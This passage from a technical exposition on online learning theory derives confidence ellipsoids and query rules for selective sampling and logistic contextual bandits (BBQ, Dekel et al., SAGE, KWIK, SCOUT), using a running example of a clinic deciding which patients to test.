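| 100 | 4.7 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.013 |

The radius depends on the number of tests, not the number of patients. When the clinic predicts instead of testing, it learns nothing, so the ellipsoid doesn't change.

Perhaps surprisingly, covering every round adds nothing to the radius. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) states the noise bound for a single round fixed in advance, and the formula is the same. Earlier approaches gave each round its own share of the failure probability, which makes the radius larger. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their radius with two older ones, by Dani and colleagues and by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis. For 10,000 tests in the setting of the table, the older formulas give about 225 and 200, while theirs gives 5.8. With a radius of 200, the possible error in a score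 after 10,000 tests would be about 4, and no score exceeds 1, so the ellipsoid would be useless to the clinic.

Even the new radius is about three times the textbook 1.96, partly because the bound allows past labels to influence which patients are tested. Lin and Ghosh (2023), in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, cite a lower bound showing that the error in a single coordinate can be larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$ when data collection is arbitrarily adaptive than when the data are independent. A clinic with a well-behaved testing rule might not need a radius this large, but the confidence bound holds without the clinic having to check its rule.

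Many papers use a shorter formula for the radius, including Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, and Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*. For contexts in the unit ball it is

$$R\sqrt{d\log\frac{1 + N/\lambda}{\delta'}} + \sqrt\lambda.$$

This follows from the determinant bound when $d \ge 2$. It doesn't follow for a single measurement ($d = 1$), because the formula then contains $\log(1/\delta')$ where the proof gives $2\log(1/\delta')$, so that case needs the longer formula.

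### From the ellipsoid to a new patient

Now a new patient arrives with context $x$. For any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid, the difference between its score for this patient and the estimated score is $x^\top(\theta - \hat\theta_t)$. Inserting $V_t^{-1/2}V_t^{1/2}$ in the middle and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|x^\top(\theta - \hat\theta_t)| = \big|(V_t^{-1/2}x)^\top\, V_t^{1/2}(\theta - \hat\theta_t)\big| \le \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le B_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

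The right-hand side is the width for this patient:

$$w_t(x) = B_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the patient's true score is within $w_t(x)$ of the estimated score. The square root shrinks as the clinic tests more patients like this one.

Baharav and colleagues, like others in the field, call this step "Hölder's inequality", which bounds an inner product by the norm of one vector times the dual norm of the other. Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case. The norms weighted by $V$ and by $V^{-1}$ are dual to each other. Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a function can change, is unrelated to this step.

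The bound holds for all $x$ simultaneously. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove it in this form first, then obtain the ellipsoid by choosing $x = V_t(\hat\theta_t - \theta^*)$. The clinic therefore doesn't need to widen the bound when it looks at thousands of patients, even if it picks out the ones with the most extreme estimated scores.

Nor can anyone improve the bound without further information about $\theta^*$. Consider the two separators

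$$\theta_\pm = \hat\theta_t \pm B_t\,\frac{V_t^{-1}x}{\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}}.$$

Both points are at distance exactly $B_t$ from the estimate, so they lie in the ellipsoid, and their scores for $x$ are $x^\top\hat\theta_t \pm w_t(x)$. The width $w_t(x)$ is therefore the largest difference from the estimated score over the ellipsoid. It can be computed quickly, without searching the ellipsoid, because the extreme point has a closed-form solution, as Dragazis and Pacchiano point out for the highest score.

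### A worked example

Suppose the clinic's design matrix and radius are

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = 2.$$

It has learned a lot about the first measurement and little about the second. The ellipsoid extends $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ from its centre along the first axis and $2/\sqrt4 = 1$ along the second. For a patient with context $(1, 0)$, the width is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{100}} = 0.2,$$

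and for a patient with context $(0.6, 0.8)$ it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{100} + \frac{0.8^2}{4}} = 2\sqrt{0.1636} \approx 0.81.$$

Both contexts have length 1, yet the score of the second patient is four times as uncertain.

Let the estimate be $\hat\theta = (0.5, 0.25)$, which gives both patients a score of 0.5. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the first patient's true score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so it must be positive. The second patient's true score lies between $-0.31$ and $1.31$, so it could have either sign. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) apply the same criterion to a different quantity in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*. Their test stops and returns a sign once the confidence interval excludes zero.

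Knowing the sign of a patient's score does not determine the label, because in the linear model a patient with a score of 0.3 is healthy with probability 35%.

The separator that gives the second patient the lowest score is about $(0.47, -0.74)$. Its length is 0.88, so the assumption that $\theta^*$ has length at most 1 does not exclude it. The width does not take the length of $\theta^*$ into account, but a clinic that knew this length to be exactly 1 could conclude that the second patient's score is positive, since every separator of that length in this ellipsoid gives a positive score.

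Whether more tests would help the clinic with the second patient depends on which patients it tests. If the radius stayed at 2, ten tests of patients with context $(0.6, 0.8)$ would bring the width just below 0.5, enough to settle the sign if the estimated score did not change. Tests of patients with context $(1, 0)$ would never be enough. They add nothing to what the clinic knows about the second measurement, so the width would stay above 0.8 however many it ran.

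The radius of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple but is optimistically small. With $\lambda = 1$, $R = 1$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, the formula gives a radius of about 4.5 for this design matrix. The widths then become 0.45 and 1.8, and the sign of the first patient's score is only just certain.

### One bound for all patients

Sometimes it is convenient to have a single number that covers every patient. Let $\lambda_{\min}(V_t)$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix, which measures how much the clinic has learned in the direction it knows least about. Since $x^\top V_t^{-1}x \le \|x\|^2/\lambda_{\min}(V_t)$, every context in the unit ball satisfies

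$$w_t(x) \le \frac{B_t}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}}.$$

Baharav and colleagues use this cruder bound in SCOUT. The clinic can calculate it from its own data without knowing anything about future patients.

In the example, with the radius back at 2, the cruder bound is $2/\sqrt4 = 1$ for both patients:

| Context | Width | Range of scores | Range under the cruder bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | −0.50 to 1.50 |
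| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.81 | −0.31 to 1.31 | −0.50 to 1.50 |

With the cruder bound, the clinic can no longer be sure of the sign of the first patient's score, although it has plenty of data on such patients. The bound is exact only for a context of length 1 in the least-known direction, here $(0, 1)$. It overstates the width most when the clinic's tests are concentrated in one direction. If the design matrix were $\mathrm{diag}(10{,}000,\ 4)$ and the radius still 2, the width for the first patient would fall to 0.02, but the cruder bound would remain at 1.

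## Testing whenever plausible separators disagree

With the width, the clinic can use a simple testing rule. It predicts if every separator in the confidence ellipsoid gives the patient's score the same sign, and it tests if any two of them disagree. The scores run from $x^\top\hat\theta_t - w_t(x)$ to $x^\top\hat\theta_t + w_t(x)$, so they all have the same sign exactly when

$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t| > w_t(x),$$

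that is, when the estimated margin exceeds the width. This rule is pessimistic because it decides as if the least favourable separator in the ellipsoid were true. As long as the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, every prediction is the one that the best linear rule would make.

At first the ellipsoid contains the zero vector, which gives every patient a score of zero, so the clinic tests everyone. Once the data rule out the zero vector, the clinic tests only patients in a wedge around the estimated boundary. In the earlier example, with design matrix $\mathrm{diag}(100, 4)$, radius 2 and estimate $(0.5, 0.25)$, the clinic predicts for patients whose contexts lie at angles between −20° and 32° from the first axis, and for their mirror images through the origin. If patients are spread evenly over the unit disk, the clinic predicts for 29% of them.

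Doubling a context doubles both its score and its width, so the decision depends only on the context's direction. In the example, a patient with context $(0.1, 0)$ has an estimated score of 0.05 and a width of 0.02. The clinic predicts "sick", although the estimated chance of being sick under the linear model is only 52.5%.

### Testing by width alone

The rule comes from research on selective sampling, where a learner predicts every label and then decides whether to pay to see the true one. BBQ, short for "Bound on Bias Query", is an early algorithm of this kind that uses only the width. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed it for the linear model, with contexts of length 1. For each new case they compute

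$$r_t = X_t^\top\big(V_{t-1} + X_tX_t^\top\big)^{-1}X_t,$$

which is small when the learner has already seen many labels for similar cases. BBQ asks for the label if $r_t > t^{-\kappa}$, where the user picks $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 in advance. (This $\kappa$ is unrelated to the curvature constant of the logistic model.)

Suppose the clinic in the example has reached its 120th patient and uses $\kappa = 1/2$, so the threshold is 0.091. A patient with context $(0.6, 0.8)$ has $r_t = 0.141$, so BBQ tests. A patient with context $(1, 0)$ has $r_t = 0.0099$, so BBQ predicts. It would predict even if the estimated score were 0.01 and the sign unclear.

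BBQ chooses whom to test without using labels, so an unlucky early result cannot stop the clinic from testing similar patients later. Such stopping would invalidate textbook confidence intervals. However, the proof covers only contexts that do not depend on earlier labels, as when patients arrive independently.

The number of tests, $N_T$, is also easy to bound. For any sequence of contexts, the values of $r_t$ for the tested patients add up to at most $d\ln(1 + N_T/d)$. Each of these values exceeds $T^{-\kappa}$, so

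$$N_T \le d\,T^{\kappa}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{N_T}{d}\Big).$$

With two measurements and $\kappa = 1/2$, this allows at most about 1,300 tests among the first 10,000 patients and 18,200 among the first million.

Bounding the mistakes is harder because of patients close to the boundary. The learner may never find out which prediction is best for them, but the best prediction is hardly better than a guess anyway. Let

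$$T_\varepsilon = \#\{t \le T : |X_t^\top\theta^*| \le \varepsilon\}$$

be the number of rounds on which even the best rule is nearly undecided. In the linear model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are the patients whose chance of being sick is between 45% and 55%. Disagreeing with the best linear rule on one of them adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the regret $R_T$, the learner's total excess chance of a wrong label over that rule. Together they add at most $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon$. The full bound for BBQ is

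$$R_T \le \min_{0<\varepsilon<1}\left(\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + (2+e)\,\lceil 1/\kappa\rceil!\,\Big(\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{1/\kappa} + \Big(1+\frac2e\Big)\frac{8d}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\Big(1+\frac{N_T}{d}\Big)\right).$$

The learner does not need to choose $\varepsilon$, since the bound holds for the best value in hindsight. The second term covers patients with clearer margins whom BBQ does not test. The third covers those it does test, whose predictions also count towards the regret. *Better Algorithms for Selective Sampling* (Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi, 2011) improves the third term from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

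### Comparing the margin with the width

BBQ can waste tests on patients in unfamiliar directions whose estimated scores are already far from zero. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, take the estimated score into account as well. Their learner asks for the label if $|X_t^\top\hat\theta_{t-1}| \le \omega_t$, where

$$\omega_t^2 = X_t^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}X_t\,\Big(1 + 4\sum_{s<t}Z_s r_s + 36\log\frac{t}{\delta}\Big).$$

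This is the sign-agreement rule with $\omega_t$ as the width and the bracket as the squared radius. The square root of the bracket is much larger than the radius that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published a year later. With two measurements, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 tests, it can reach 22.6, compared with 5.8 for the newer radius. The number of tests needed to reduce a width to a given value grows roughly with the square of the radius, so the older formula needs about 15 times as many.

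In the journal version, Dekel and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $T \ge 3$,

$$R_T \le \inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + O\Big(\frac{d\log T + \log(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right\}, \qquad N_T \le \inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{T_\varepsilon + O\Big(\frac{d^2\log^2(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\right\}.$$

These bounds hold even if an adversary picks each context after seeing the earlier labels.

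This bound on the number of tests includes $T_\varepsilon$, unlike BBQ's bound. The clinic tests a patient only if the estimated margin is at most the width. The true score differs from the estimate by at most the width, so the true margin is at most twice the width. So every tested patient either has a true margin of at most $\varepsilon$, and counts towards $T_\varepsilon$, or has a width above $\varepsilon/2$. The number of tests of the second kind is limited, because each adds at least a minimum amount to the sum of the $r_t$, which grows only logarithmically.

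When the learner does not ask for a label, its prediction has the right sign and adds no regret, so all of its regret comes from predictions it makes just before asking. The clinic outputs the test result for the patients it tests, so it has no regret of this kind while the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$.

If patients are spread evenly over the unit disk, 12.7% have margins of at most 0.1 and 1.3% have margins of at most 0.01. For small $\varepsilon$, $T_\varepsilon$ is about $1.27\,\varepsilon T$. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of tests grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the share of patients tested falls about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in patients. More generally, Dekel and colleagues show that if the share of margins below $\varepsilon$ is at most $c\,\varepsilon^\rho$, the bound on the number of tests grows as $T^{2/(\rho+2)}$,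 again up to logarithmic factors.

The regret bound has large constants, so it is informative only when there are many patients. For 10,000 patients on the disk and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 6,700, but a learner that got every sign wrong would have a regret of only about 4,200. For a million patients, the bound is about 39,000, while getting every sign wrong would give a regret of about 424,000.

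In some of their experiments, Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi saw this algorithm ask for every label over a long initial stretch. Their variant, DGS-Mod, replaces the bracket with

$$2a\log t\,\Big(4\sum_{s<t}Z_sr_s + 36\log\frac t\delta\Big),$$

where the user sets $a > 0$. A small $a$ saves tests, but the learner may then predict the wrong sign for some cases without testing them. With high probability, the number of such errors is at most

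$$1 + \frac23\exp\left(\frac1a\Big(\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{24} + 1\Big)\right).$$

For a separator of length 1, the bound is 2.9 at $a = 1$ and about 22,000 at $a = 0.1$. At round 10,000, DGS-Mod has a lower threshold than the original only if $a$ is below about 0.054, where the bound exceeds 100 million. So the theorem does not explain why cutting the threshold this far is safe, although DGS-Mod performed much better than the original in the experiments. BBQ performed best when the data followed the linear model.

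According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), least-squares methods like these may become too slow when the learner has asked for many labels. This mainly affects versions that use kernels to fit nonlinear boundaries, where the work per round grows with the square of the number of labels. With $d$ measurements per example, the algorithm of Dekel and colleagues takes on the order of $d^2$ steps per round, however many labels it has.

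### Replacing least squares

The same comparison works for models that are not linear. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, let the user choose a class of models $\mathcal F$ and any online regression method whose total loss stays close to that of the best model in the class. Let $f_t$ be the method's model at round $t$. In the simplest case, with two labels and squared loss, the width is

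$$\Delta_t(x) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}|f(x) - f_t(x)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s<t}Z_s\big(f(X_s) - f_s(X_s)\big)^2 \le \Psi,$$

where $\Psi$ depends on how well the regression method performs. Their algorithm, SAGE, asks for the label if $|f_t(x)| \le \Delta_t(x)$. The models that satisfy the constraint take the place of the ellipsoid. If $\mathcal F$ contains only linear scores, the constraint is quadratic in $\theta$, so it again describes an ellipsoid.

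With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues obtain

$$R_T \lesssim \inf_\varepsilon\left\{\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{\varepsilon}\right\}, \qquad N_T \lesssim \inf_\varepsilon\left\{T_\varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}\cdot\mathfrak E}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}$ bounds the regression method's excess loss and is of order $d\log T$ for linear models. The other factor, $\mathfrak E$, is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of contexts in which, at each step, some model differs noticeably from the truth despite nearly matching it on all earlier contexts. For linear models it is of order $d$, which gives the same $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ as before.

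For richer classes, the eluder dimension can be very large, and the learner may then need many tests even when every margin is clear. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of $\sqrt T$ models for which any algorithm that queries fewer than $\sqrt T$ labels has regret at least $\sqrt T$ on some problem with clear margins.

Their results also cover logistic labels, for which $T_\varepsilon$ is the number of patients whose probabilities of being sick and healthy differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

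### Knowing the score instead of the sign

A stricter approach requires the learner to estimate the score itself to within a chosen accuracy before it predicts. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a KWIK learner as one that answers each question with either a number or "I don't know". The run fails if any number is more than $\varepsilon$ from the true expected value, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The learner receives a noisy observation only when it answers "I don't know", and the number of such answers must be bounded.

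For example, a KWIK learner needs $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$ tosses to learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 5\%$, that is 185 tosses.

For linear scores, Li and colleagues credit the first solution to Strehl and Littman. *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses their algorithm to learn how an environment responds to actions. The algorithm outputs "I don't know" on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ times, up to logarithmic factors. Without noise, $d$ times would suffice. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) reduces both the number of observations needed and the computing time.

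A second version of BBQ gives a similar guarantee with far fewer labels, provided that contexts do not react to earlier labels. The user supplies $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and Parametric BBQ asks for the label when

$$\big[\varepsilon - r_t - s_t\big]_+ < \|q_t\|\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2t(t+1)}{\delta}}.$$

The vector $q_t$ holds the coefficients on past labels in the estimated score, so the right-hand side bounds the error due to noise. The sum $r_t + s_t$, where $s_t$ is the length of $(V_{t-1} + X_tX_t^\top)^{-1}X_t$, bounds the error from shrinking the estimated weight vector towards zero. The learner therefore asks for the label whenever the error due to noise could exceed what remains of the allowed error after subtracting $r_t + s_t$.

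Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one on every round without a query. Their algorithm makes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. With two measurements ($d = 2$) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d/\varepsilon^2$ is 200, while $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ is 80,000. In a simulation with 10,000 contexts on the unit circle, the largest error was so far below $\varepsilon$ that they call the algorithm "dramatically underconfident".

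With a confidence ellipsoid, the clinic could satisfy the KWIK requirement by answering only when the width is at most $\varepsilon$. This rule can be stricter or more lenient than sign agreement. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a patient with an estimated score of 0.5 and a width of 0.2 gets "I don't know", although the sign is certain. A patient with an estimated score of 0 and a width of 0.05 gets an answer, but only that the chance of being sick is about 50%.

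Li and colleagues describe an algorithm for labels without noise. It keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data so far, predicts when they all agree, and otherwise asks for the label. Each label it asks for eliminates at least one hypothesis. In their example, one patron of a bar starts fights unless another, a peacemaker, is also present. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times before he can predict every evening whether there will be a fight.

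*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) studies classifiers that may decline to answer but must never be wrong when they do. It also assumes noise-free labels, and shows how to use results about such classifiers to derive how many labels a learner needs. For linear classifiers and contexts drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, the saving in labels is exponential.

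Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a version for probabilities, in which the learner answers if the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. It adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

### Certain signs and noisy labels

Without noise, sign agreement would also make the clinic safe. With noisy labels, it does not limit the error share.

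For example, suppose that $\theta^* = (0.2, 0.98)$ in the linear model and every patient has the context $(1, 0)$. Each patient then has a score of 0.2 and is sick with probability 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, every separator in the ellipsoid gives this context a positive score after about 500 tests. The clinic then stops testing and predicts "sick" for everyone, and each prediction is wrong with probability 0.4. Without new test results, the ellipsoid and the clinic's decisions never change.

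| Patients so far | Tests | Expected share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 571 | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 38% |

A larger ellipsoid would delay the first prediction, but the error share would still approach 40%. The same happens in the logistic model if every patient has a score of 0.405. For any limit $\alpha$ below 50%, the clinic can learn some patients' signs with certainty and still predict wrongly for them more often than $\alpha$. In the linear model, these are the patients with margins between 0 and $1 - 2\alpha$.

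The problem also arises when patients differ. On the disk, the share of patients tested under sign agreement falls towards zero, so the error share approaches that of a clinic that predicts for everyone, which is 28.8% in the linear model and 39.7% in the logistic one. With logistic labels and a 5% limit, the oracle policy tests 83.5% of patients. A clinic using sign agreement would eventually test far fewer, but it would break the limit.

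Baharav and colleagues describe the oracle test rate $p^*$ as analogous to $T_\varepsilon$, since both measure how many patients are close to the boundary. The analogy is limited because the analysis can choose $\varepsilon$ freely and shrink it as data accumulate, while the error limit fixes the oracle threshold $\tau^*$. KWIK learners also do not keep to an error limit, since they stop testing once they can accurately estimate a patient's chance of being sick, even if that chance is about 60%. A rule with an explicit error limit, such as SCOUT, therefore has to keep testing until the margin is clearly above a positive threshold.

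## Confidence ellipsoids for logistic labels

SCOUT needs a bound on the error in its estimated scores to tell whether a margin is clearly above a positive threshold. The least-squares ellipsoid gives such a bound for the linear model, where the expected label equals the score. SCOUT assumes logistic labels, which require a different estimate and a larger ellipsoid.

### From least squares to maximum likelihood

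If labels are $-1$ and $+1$, the expected label under the logistic model is $2\mu(u) - 1$ for a patient with score $u$. This is 0.46 at a score of 1, 0.76 at 2 and 0.96 at 4. If a clinic fits a straight line to these labels, the slope depends on which patients it tests. It is about 0.5 for patients near the boundary and about 0.24 for patients with scores around 4. For scores up to 1, the curve is nearly straight and the bias is small. But the bias remains as labels accumulate and the ellipsoid shrinks, so the ellipsoid can eventually exclude the true separator.

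The usual remedy is maximum likelihood, which picks the separator that makes the observed labels most probable. With labels 0 and 1, Baharav and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_{s} Z_s\Big[y_s\log\mu(X_s^\top\theta) + (1-y_s)\log\big(1-\mu(X_s^\top\theta)\big)\Big] - \frac12\|\theta\|^2.$$

The last term pulls the weights towards zero, as in least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g_t(\hat\theta_t) = \sum_s Z_s\,y_sX_s, \qquad\text{where}\quad g_t(\theta) = \sum_s Z_s\,\mu(X_s^\top\theta)X_s + \theta.$$

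Apart from the pull towards zero, the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ therefore makes the predicted probabilities match the labels when both are summed over the tested contexts. The estimate has no closed form, but the objective has a single peak, which a standard numerical method finds quickly.

The three tested patients from earlier had contexts $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.5, -0.3)$ and $(-0.6, -0.4)$, and only the first was sick. The estimate for these patients is $(0.21,\ 0.52)$. Without the last term there would be no estimate, because the separator $(0.1,\ 1)$ gives the sick patient a positive score and the two healthy ones negative scores, so doubling its length always makes the labels more probable.

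### The curvature constant

Let $\varepsilon_s = y_s - \mu(X_s^\top\theta^*)$ be the noise in a label. The condition for the estimate then becomes

$$g_t(\hat\theta_t) - g_t(\theta^*) = \sum_s Z_s\,\varepsilon_sX_s - \theta^*.$$

The right-hand side consists of accumulated noise and the pull towards zero, and the argument we used for the linear model bounds both. But the left-hand side is a difference between predicted probabilities, and the clinic needs a bound on scores.

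To convert one into the other, it has to divide by the slope of the logistic function, $\mu(u)(1-\mu(u))$. The slope is 1/4 at a score of zero and falls quickly on either side. The curvature constant $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope, so for scores between $-S$ and $S$

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{S} + e^{-S}.$$

| Largest score $S$ | Range of probabilities | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 5.1 |
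| 5 | 0.7% to 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.005% to 99.995% | about 22,000 |

An error of 0.001 in a patient's probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the score near the boundary, but one of about 0.15 at a score of 5. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of online advertising, where people click on perhaps one advertisement in a thousand and $\kappa$ is about 1,000.

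In SCOUT's setting no score exceeds 1, and Baharav and colleagues use the bound $\kappa \le 6$. The constant is small because the model includes no patients whose label is nearly certain. Including them would require a longer separator, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the separator's length.

### The ellipsoid in SCOUT

SCOUT takes its ellipsoid from a lemma in the appendix of Faury and colleagues. The lemma needs a set $\Theta$ of allowed separators, for which the unit ball will do here. For any two allowed separators, the slopes involved are at least $1/\kappa$, which leads to

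$$\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|_{V_t} \le \kappa\,\|g_t(\theta_1) - g_t(\theta_2)\|_{V_t^{-1}}, \qquad V_t = \kappa I + \sum_s Z_s\,X_sX_s^\top.$$

The clinic cannot simply apply this to $\hat\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$, because the estimate may be longer than 1. Some slopes could then be smaller than $1/\kappa$. SCOUT therefore replaces the estimate with a projection, the allowed separator whose predictions are closest to those of the estimate:

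$$\theta_t^L = \arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\|g_t(\theta) - g_t(\hat\theta_t)\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

Since $\theta^*$ is itself allowed, $\theta_t^L$ is at least as close to the estimate in this distance as $\theta^*$ is. By the triangle inequality, the projection at most doubles the bound:

$$\|\theta_t^L - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \le 2\kappa\,\|g_t(\hat\theta_t) - g_t(\theta^*)\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The projection is a non-convex problem, so a numerical search can get stuck at a point that is not the minimum. Faury and colleagues note that the projection is unnecessary when the estimate is already in the allowed set, which they say is usually the case in practice. This may be less common for SCOUT, because $\theta^*$ has length exactly 1 and lies on the edge of the unit ball. With many labels, the estimate would fall outside the ball about half the time. Allowing separators up to length 1.3 would make this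 rare and raise $\kappa$ only from 5.1 to 5.9. Baharav and colleagues omit the projection in the simplified version they use for simulations.

Bounding the noise gives the ellipsoid $\{\theta\in\Theta : \|\theta - \theta_t^L\|_{V_t} \le B_t\}$ with radius

$$B_t = 2\kappa\left(1 + \sqrt{\log\frac1{\delta'} + 2d\log\Big(1 + \frac{N_t}{\kappa d}\Big)}\right),$$

where $N_t$ is the number of labelled patients behind the estimate. The 2 comes from the projection and $\kappa$ from the conversion of probabilities into scores. The 1 covers the pull towards zero and the square root covers the noise, as in the linear model. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ in every round.

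SCOUT sets $\delta' = \delta/7$. With two measurements, $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa = 5.09$ and 10,000 labels,

$$B_t = 10.17 \times \big(1 + \sqrt{4.94 + 4\times 6.89}\big) \approx 68.$$

If the tested patients are spread evenly over the unit disk, the score of a patient with a context of length 1 could then be off by up to 1.4. No score exceeds 1, so the bound is still useless for that patient. Bringing the possible error below 1 takes about 20,000 labels.

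Much of this radius comes from loose constants. Labels of 0 and 1 are 1 apart, so the sub-Gaussian constant $R$ is 1/2, and the pull towards zero contributes at most $1/\sqrt\kappa$. With these values in the noise bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the same proof gives a radius of 29. When the estimate is already allowed, the factor of 2 also disappears, and the radius is 15.

### Using the noise level of each patient

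The ellipsoid combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope, but no patient has both, because the variance of a logistic label equals the slope of the logistic curve, $\mu(u)(1-\mu(u))$. Where the curve is flat, nearly all labels are the same, so they contain little noise.

Suppose the clinic tests $n$ patients who all have a score of 5. Their labels have a standard deviation of 0.08, and dividing by the slope of 0.0066 gives a standard error of about $12/\sqrt n$ for the score. Assuming the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, gives $75/\sqrt n$. In general, using the actual standard deviation reduces the factor multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ from $\kappa/2$ to $\sqrt\kappa$. For $S = 1$, SCOUT's own setting, this reduction is small, from 2.5 to 2.3.

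To take advantage of the lower noise, Faury and colleagues prove a new noise bound in which each context has its own variance as a weight. Their matrix is

$$H_t(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_s Z_s\,\mu'(X_s^\top\theta)\,X_sX_s^\top,$$

and their confidence set contains the allowed separators with

$$\|g_t(\theta) - g_t(\hat\theta_t)\|_{H_t(\theta)^{-1}} \le \gamma_t.$$

The radius $\gamma_t$ does not contain $\kappa$. Converting the radius into a distance between separators multiplies it by $1 + 2S$ if the estimate is allowed and by $2(1 + 2S)$ otherwise. At $S = 5$, a factor of 11 replaces a $\kappa$ of 150. At $S = 1$, the larger constants outweigh the gain. In the example with 10,000 labels, using the $\lambda$ that Faury and colleagues recommend, this distance is about twice SCOUT's radius.

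### Sets based on the likelihood

Another way to avoid $\kappa$ is to keep every allowed separator that explains the labels almost as well as the best one. Writing $\mathcal L_t(\theta)$ for the negative log-likelihood, the set is

$$\{\theta\in\Theta : \mathcal L_t(\theta) - \mathcal L_t(\hat\theta_t) \le \beta_t\}.$$

Abeille and colleagues, in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), built on the locally weighted set. According to *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023), they relaxed a non-convex set into a convex one of this kind. Its radius still grew polynomially with $S$. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, removed that growth. For logistic labels, their result gives

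$$\beta_t = \log\frac1{\delta'} + d\log\max\Big\{e,\ \frac{2eS(1+S/2)N_t}{d}\Big\},$$

so $S$ appears only inside a logarithm.

Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, obtain a smaller radius by imagining a forecaster who gives a probability for each label before seeing it. Each round has a ratio, which is the probability the forecaster gave the observed label divided by that label's probability under $\theta^*$. The running product of these ratios is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it stays below $1/\delta'$ in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta'$, so the forecaster's total log-likelihood never exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by more than $\log(1/\delta')$. If the forecaster's total log-likelihood is also guaranteed to be within some amount of that of the best separator in hindsight, then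 that of $\theta^*$ must be within that amount plus $\log(1/\delta')$. The proof only requires that such a forecaster exists, so nobody has to run it. The argument never turns probabilities into scores, so $\kappa$ does not appear.

With the penalty $\|\theta\|^2/(2S^2)$ added to the negative log-likelihood, their radius is at most

$$\beta_t = \frac12 + \frac d2\log\Big(1 + \frac{S^2N_t}{4d}\Big) + \log\frac1{\delta'}.$$

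For $S = 1$, this is the penalty SCOUT uses. In the running example, $\beta_t$ is 12.6, while Lee and colleagues' formula gives 26.2. $\beta_t$ appears to be the smallest explicit radius published by late 2026 for patients chosen based on earlier labels.

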